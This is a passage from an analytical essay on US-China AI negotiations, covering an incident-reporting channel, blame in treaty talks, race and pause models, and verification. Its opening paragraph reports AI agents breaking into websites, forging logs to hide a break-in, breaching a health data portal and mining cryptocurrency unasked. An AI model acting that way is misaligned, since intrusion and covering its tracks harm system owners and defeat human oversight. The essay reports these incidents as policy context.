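The governments' strongest shared interest concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision. In the spring of 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. In July, nearly 700 such agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by forging logs. According to VOA, Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* mentions intrusions into several American government sites.

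China has had accidents of its own. Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to. In March 2026, the Chinese government banned state workers from using a popular agent over worries about leaked data.

None of these reports describes an American agent escaping into a Chinese system. If that happened, Chinese officials would find an intruder that came from an American company, behaved like a hacker and covered its tracks, and they might reasonably conclude that the American government had sent it. A quick message from Washington could prevent a retaliation that neither side wanted, and Washington would want the same from Beijing if a Chinese agent escaped.

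Governments can also use such incidents to accuse each other. After the OpenAI cases, Chinese officials could say with some justification that America was the main source of the danger. Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". He may have meant deliberate attacks, but American AI agents had carried out the year's best-known intrusion only a few months earlier.

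This affects how the governments would use an incident channel, because a government that reports an accident also gives its rival evidence to use against it. Suppose admitting an accident does a government 1 unit of harm through embarrassment. Hiding one does no harm unless the other side discovers it, but discovery does 10 units of harm because the accident then looks like an attack. The government should report whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. If its rival turns every report into a press campaign, so that admitting an accident does 5 units of harm, the government should report only when the chance is above 50 percent. A government that wants to hear about its rival's accidents therefore has a reason not to exploit the reports in public. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, similarly thinks the channel will last only if the two sides protect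 the sensitive information that passes through it.

The two governments would also have to agree on what to report. VOA collected several proposals. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The takeover of the German website would probably not meet Chan's test, but a similar takeover of a US or Chinese website would meet Triolo's. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents to it.

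Earlier direct lines between the two countries have not worked reliably. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the two sides could readily set up the new channel but doubts whether they would use it effectively. After the Shenzhen meeting, it was still unclear what the channel would cover and how it would work.

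## What the cases share and how far the AI talks resemble them

The table compares the eight main cases. Some entries, particularly in the last column, are judgements from thin evidence.

| Case | Decision rule | Main audience | Evidence of an agreement zone | Who took the blame | Did fear of blame change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Majority in the commission, veto in the Security Council | UN members | Little; each side wanted the other to take an irreversible step first | Each side blamed the other | Unclear |
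| Disarmament talks, 1955 | Consent of all five members | UN members | None on abolishing nuclear weapons; possible on armies and tests | Moscow, then Washington after its reservation | Yes: Washington kept making offers it no longer believed in |
| Madrid conference, 1991 | Each party chose whether to come | The United States | Strong: everybody came | Nobody | Probably, in the last quarrels over procedure |
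| Bioweapons protocol, 2001 | Consensus | Other governments | Weak: Washington ruled out any version, and others had doubts | The United States | Not the refusal itself, but probably how others spoke |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Consensus | Developing countries and the press | Good for voluntary pledges, poor for a binding treaty | China, Denmark and the West | Probably: it helped bring emerging powers to accept the accord |
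| Shipping charge, 2025 | Majority to adjourn, two thirds to adopt | Voters at home, other governments | A majority in April 2025, before the American threats | The United States and oil producers | Not in Washington; others may have preferred delay to an open no |
| AI summits, 2023–26 | Each government chose whether to sign | The press, other governments | Good for vague statements | The United States and Britain, briefly, in 2025 | Little sign of it |
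| US–China AI talks, 2024–26 | Consent of both | Voters at home, third countries | Good for an incident channel; untested on harder subjects | Each side blames the other | Unclear |

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a government gave up a treaty it would have signed in private because it preferred to see a rival refuse in public. The closest candidates are the veto clause in the Baruch Plan and the Soviet proposal of May 1955, but the evidence about motive is poor for both.

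Fear of blame had clearer effects in 1955, before Madrid, and at Copenhagen, but each time a government could avoid blame without giving up much. No case shows a government making a major concession because it feared blame.

Governments could hide their doubts more easily when talks worked by consensus than in a recorded vote. But even after the shipping vote, critics named only the loudest opponents.

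These cases are all famous, most of them because they failed amid accusations, so they are a biased sample. Suppose a hundred governments are tempted to refuse a treaty and ninety give way to avoid blame. Historians will study the ten refusals and may conclude that blame deters nobody. The sample also exaggerates how common accusations are, because historians write few books about talks that fail quietly. The United States had a leading part in all eight cases, so some of the patterns may be due more to American diplomacy than to blame.

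### Whose opinion a refusal would change

According to the blame model, a government gains most from a rival's refusal when the audience has not yet made up its mind about the rival. In the missile-test example, the two kinds of B differ by 0.5 in the strictness they prefer. If American voters think it 90 percent likely that China is intransigent, a Chinese refusal moves their estimate of China's position by only 0.05. If Indonesians think it 50 percent likely, the same refusal moves their estimate by 0.25. With the other numbers unchanged, both conditions for a proposal designed to be refused hold for the Indonesian audience and fail for the American one.

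Each power should therefore have a weak motive to expose its rival to audiences at home and a stronger one to do so before third countries. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which both powers would like to win over. Tran calls them technological swing states because they have real technical capacity and have not committed to either side. They delay, side with different powers on different subjects, and offer to translate between rival sets of rules. They are deliberately vague because they could lose chips or markets by choosing early.

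Such governments are open to persuasion but reluctant to punish anyone. India wanted both American and Chinese support for its summit declaration, and joined an American supply-chain partnership the same week. If India privately concluded that Beijing or Washington had wrecked an AI agreement, it would have good reasons not to say so. In the model, a change of opinion is a gain in itself, so the model probably overstates how much either power could gain from persuading these governments.

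A government may also need its rival's leader too much to expose him. After the November meeting in Shenzhen, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued that Chinese officials blamed divisions inside the Trump administration for the latest chip rules and so had an incentive to protect their relationship with Trump himself. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes her saying that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls. Embarrassing Trump over AI would have made that harder. The one-round model leaves out this kind of restraint.

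Exposure does not threaten a leader who is proud to refuse, and looking unwilling to compromise helps if the audience wants weak rules or none. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Prominent Chinese scientists have been almost as direct in opposing a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

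It is less certain that American voters want this. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump may still gain from refusing, because his supporters could like the general idea but dislike any treaty he calls globalist.

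### Waiting while the technology changes

In Fearon's waiting contest, the treaty is worth the same whenever the parties sign it, but AI is changing too fast for that to be true of an AI treaty. A government that fears accidents loses more from each month without an agreement than one that expects to pull ahead, because the latter can bargain from a stronger position later. When neither side knows how much the other loses by waiting, the government that expects to pull ahead tends to hold out longer and get the treaty it prefers. The deadlock will be longest if both governments expect to pull ahead, which may well be true of the United States and China.

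Fast progress also has the same effect as impatience. A government that expects AI to settle the balance of power within a few years cares little about gains after that. If it discounts the future at 50 percent a year instead of 10, the expected deadlock in the earlier example falls from two and a half years to six months. But the treaty is much harder to enforce, because each side will comply only if the other would catch it cheating within about ten months, rather than four years.

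A pause also becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). In its model, two countries stop improving their best systems, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it restarted two years later. As the pause goes on, the other country has less time to react, so it needs more monitoring. The agreement no longer makes sense for a country once the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than that country gains from the pause.

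In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the beginning. The pause lasts about 25 months if both countries do matched safety research during it and each can verify the other's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these.

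The numbers are illustrative and the gains are assumed, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. Gan's monitoring costs cover only resources and leave out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which worried the Soviet Union in 1946 and the United States in 2001. Including that risk would make agreement even harder. If the general result is right, the two governments would have to renegotiate the terms as computing power grew, and each renegotiation could start another waiting contest.

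The leader in AI may be able to wait longer than politicians assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow and learn from American work. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. The article concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead or needing an agreement with China.

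Gan's model supports part of this, since a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. That time runs out, but while it lasts, a Chinese refusal is a weaker excuse for not slowing down than American politicians suggest.

### When accusations could cause a race

Many people describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this by measuring a country's security as U = m − ψn, where m is the country's own AI capability, n is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number showing how much the rivalry matters. A country that slows down alone reduces m and becomes less secure. This follows almost directly from the formula, which leaves out the danger that AI escapes control.

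*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that danger. Two countries each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both. The main variable is how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, a 15 percent risk of it outweighs even a certain win. The other variables are the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Different values of these variables lead to four situations. The last column of the table applies the paper's results to blame, which the paper does not discuss.

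| Situation | What the countries do | Could accusations change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Both fear catastrophe so much that racing is not worthwhile | Both pause | Hardly |
| Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Yes |
| The leader fears catastrophe, but the follower sees a chance to overtake | The leader pauses and the follower races | Hardly |
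| Both fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe | Both race | Hardly |

In the second situation, a country races only because it expects its rival to race. Public claims that the rival will never stop can create that expectation and so cause the race. In the fourth situation, the governments would race even if each fully believed the other. How much the accusations matter therefore depends largely on which situation the United States and China are in, and nobody knows how Trump or Xi would weigh a catastrophe against a defeat.

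Roussel and colleagues accept that the range of conditions for a joint pause looks small now, but argue that it is growing because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, whose 2025 statement called for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe. The public fear the paper cites is also weak evidence about the two leaders, who would make the decision.

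### Evidence in private hands

Outsiders could count missiles and see who attended a conference, but AI systems are much harder to check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that measures of its capabilities are often wrong. Fearon expects vague commitments where governments cannot enforce a treaty, and the AI summits fit that expectation. Proposals meant to be refused should also be easier to make here than in most fields.

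Better verification could help, though a country might find it easy to restart suddenly under an agreement based on verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement would give the first country to cheat the smallest advantage in the race. It concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably still be more stable, because a cheat would struggle to build a large lead before the other side responded.

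In the nuclear talks, governments held most of the evidence and hid it from one another, but much of the relevant knowledge about AI belongs to a few companies. If a government gives the excuse that no inspection could detect a forbidden training run, it may lack the evidence to judge whether that is true. Other governments have to ask the developers, who have an interest in the answer. Xue Lan, who moderated the Hong Kong forum, warned that the companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits set for it.

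Companies also use foreign rivals as an argument against rules at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a vast project to build human-level AI. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

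Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He argues that officials and companies in both countries use this idea, and that it reduces international cooperation to "toothless declarations of principle". The AI Now Institute calls the language of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government support. A company could still be right about China even if it benefits from fear of China.

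Several researchers think China's part in the race to superintelligence is at least exaggerated. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power for a national effort to build either. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a researcher who says the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States.

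These sources are not fully independent, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues cite it. On the other side, the head of Alibaba announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A government that is behind also has good reason not to say that it is racing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars agree on a more limited point: AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because the technology has so many uses, but it could include an arms race in military AI.

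The rhetoric may cause harm before any negotiation begins. In the blame model, A has to make an offer before anyone can blame B for refusing it, and the audience learns something from B's answer. A politician or company that says China would never agree gets much of the benefit without making an offer, and nobody learns whether the claim is true.

Such claims can also weaken people on the other side who want an agreement. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American AI plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules. This is one person's remark, reported secondhand, but if it is accurate, such rhetoric could change a government's position as well as its image.

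### An explanation without blame

A sceptic can explain almost everything in the AI talks without mentioning blame. The United States wants to keep its lead, China does not want to make that lead permanent, and neither can be sure of catching the other cheating. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Gan's model has no audience, and agreement still fails whenever monitoring costs too much.

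This explanation fits the record well. The governments agreed on nuclear launch decisions and an incident channel, which required small concessions, but have not agreed on chips or the pace of development, which would require large ones. It also fits the older cases. Verification was a central objection in 1955 and in 2001, and officials raised it in private as well as in public. On limits to the pace of development, the sceptic's argument is stronger at present, because the governments' interests clearly conflict and nobody has shown that either government passed up a deal.

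The explanation is weaker in two places. First, interests depend partly on beliefs. A government that thinks its rival is certain to race has a different interest from one that thinks its rival might stop, and years of speeches and lobbying affect which it believes. Politicians might get their views from newspaper advertisements even if, as the sceptic can reply, the intelligence agencies that advise them do not.

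The second is the incident channel, where the two governments' interests mostly coincide and little verification is needed. They announced it in September 2026. In December, the Free Press Journal, citing a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that its status was unclear and that Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. Conflicting interests do not explain this slow progress well, and blame does not explain it much better, because neither government has publicly accused the other of delaying the channel. The most likely cause is ordinary bureaucratic slowness.

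### Six remedies

Closed talks remove the reward for making a rival refuse in public, but they also remove the fear of blame that can push the parties to settle. Outsiders also cannot check the result. For example, the public has only Bessent's account of the statement on human control of military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Ending closed talks with a joint written text would solve part of this problem.

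A chair can also write a single text for everybody. Since no government wrote it, none can easily accuse another of inserting a joker, a term meant to make the other side refuse. However, Tóth's text on biological weapons let governments praise a treaty that they expected Washington to block, and the Danish drafts at Copenhagen became a grievance themselves. A chair for AI talks would need the confidence of both Washington and Beijing. Tran thinks that countries such as Singapore could fill a role like this when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims. But a country that depends on both powers may avoid writing anything that either would dislike.

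Voting stops a single country from ending the talks by refusing to agree. It would help less with frontier AI, because a majority that outvoted the United States or China would get a treaty that did not bind the companies that matter most. The shipping vote also showed that a powerful opponent can threaten the other voters one at a time. Voting makes more sense for rules that the majority can usefully follow without those two countries, such as a common format for reporting incidents.

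Some research supports starting with a small group. Hope (2014) describes a simulation of the United Nations climate talks that three American academics ran tens of thousands of times. Success became less likely as the number of countries grew, when their emissions differed, or when too many of them began with large demands. Side deals before the main talks helped, and the researchers thought that deals among small countries might achieve more in the long run than one between the United States and China.

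But a small group can offend those it leaves out, as it did at Copenhagen. The US–China talks already have only two parties, so a large membership can't be holding them back. An agreement between the two would also leave out developers in other countries, including any that build on open models.

Governments can easily accept narrow technical channels because they have to commit to so little. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that the two countries should put the incident mechanism into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. Engineers could do much of this without settling which country is ahead. The objection is that a channel can lapse without anyone refusing to continue it, and that governments may meanwhile present it as progress on subjects it does not cover.

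Neutral fact-finding would address blame most directly, because an independent body could record each side's offers and refusals and tell the audience when a government had passed up a deal. The body would need to see private offers, and governments might stop sharing them after its first unwelcome report. Both sides could instead leave sealed offers with a third party, which would publish them only if the talks failed, but then each side would write its offer with publication in mind.

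A body with a narrower mandate could, like the United Nations panel, assess only technical claims. It could judge whether a disputed inspection would have detected a forbidden training run, but not a government's motives for refusing the inspection.
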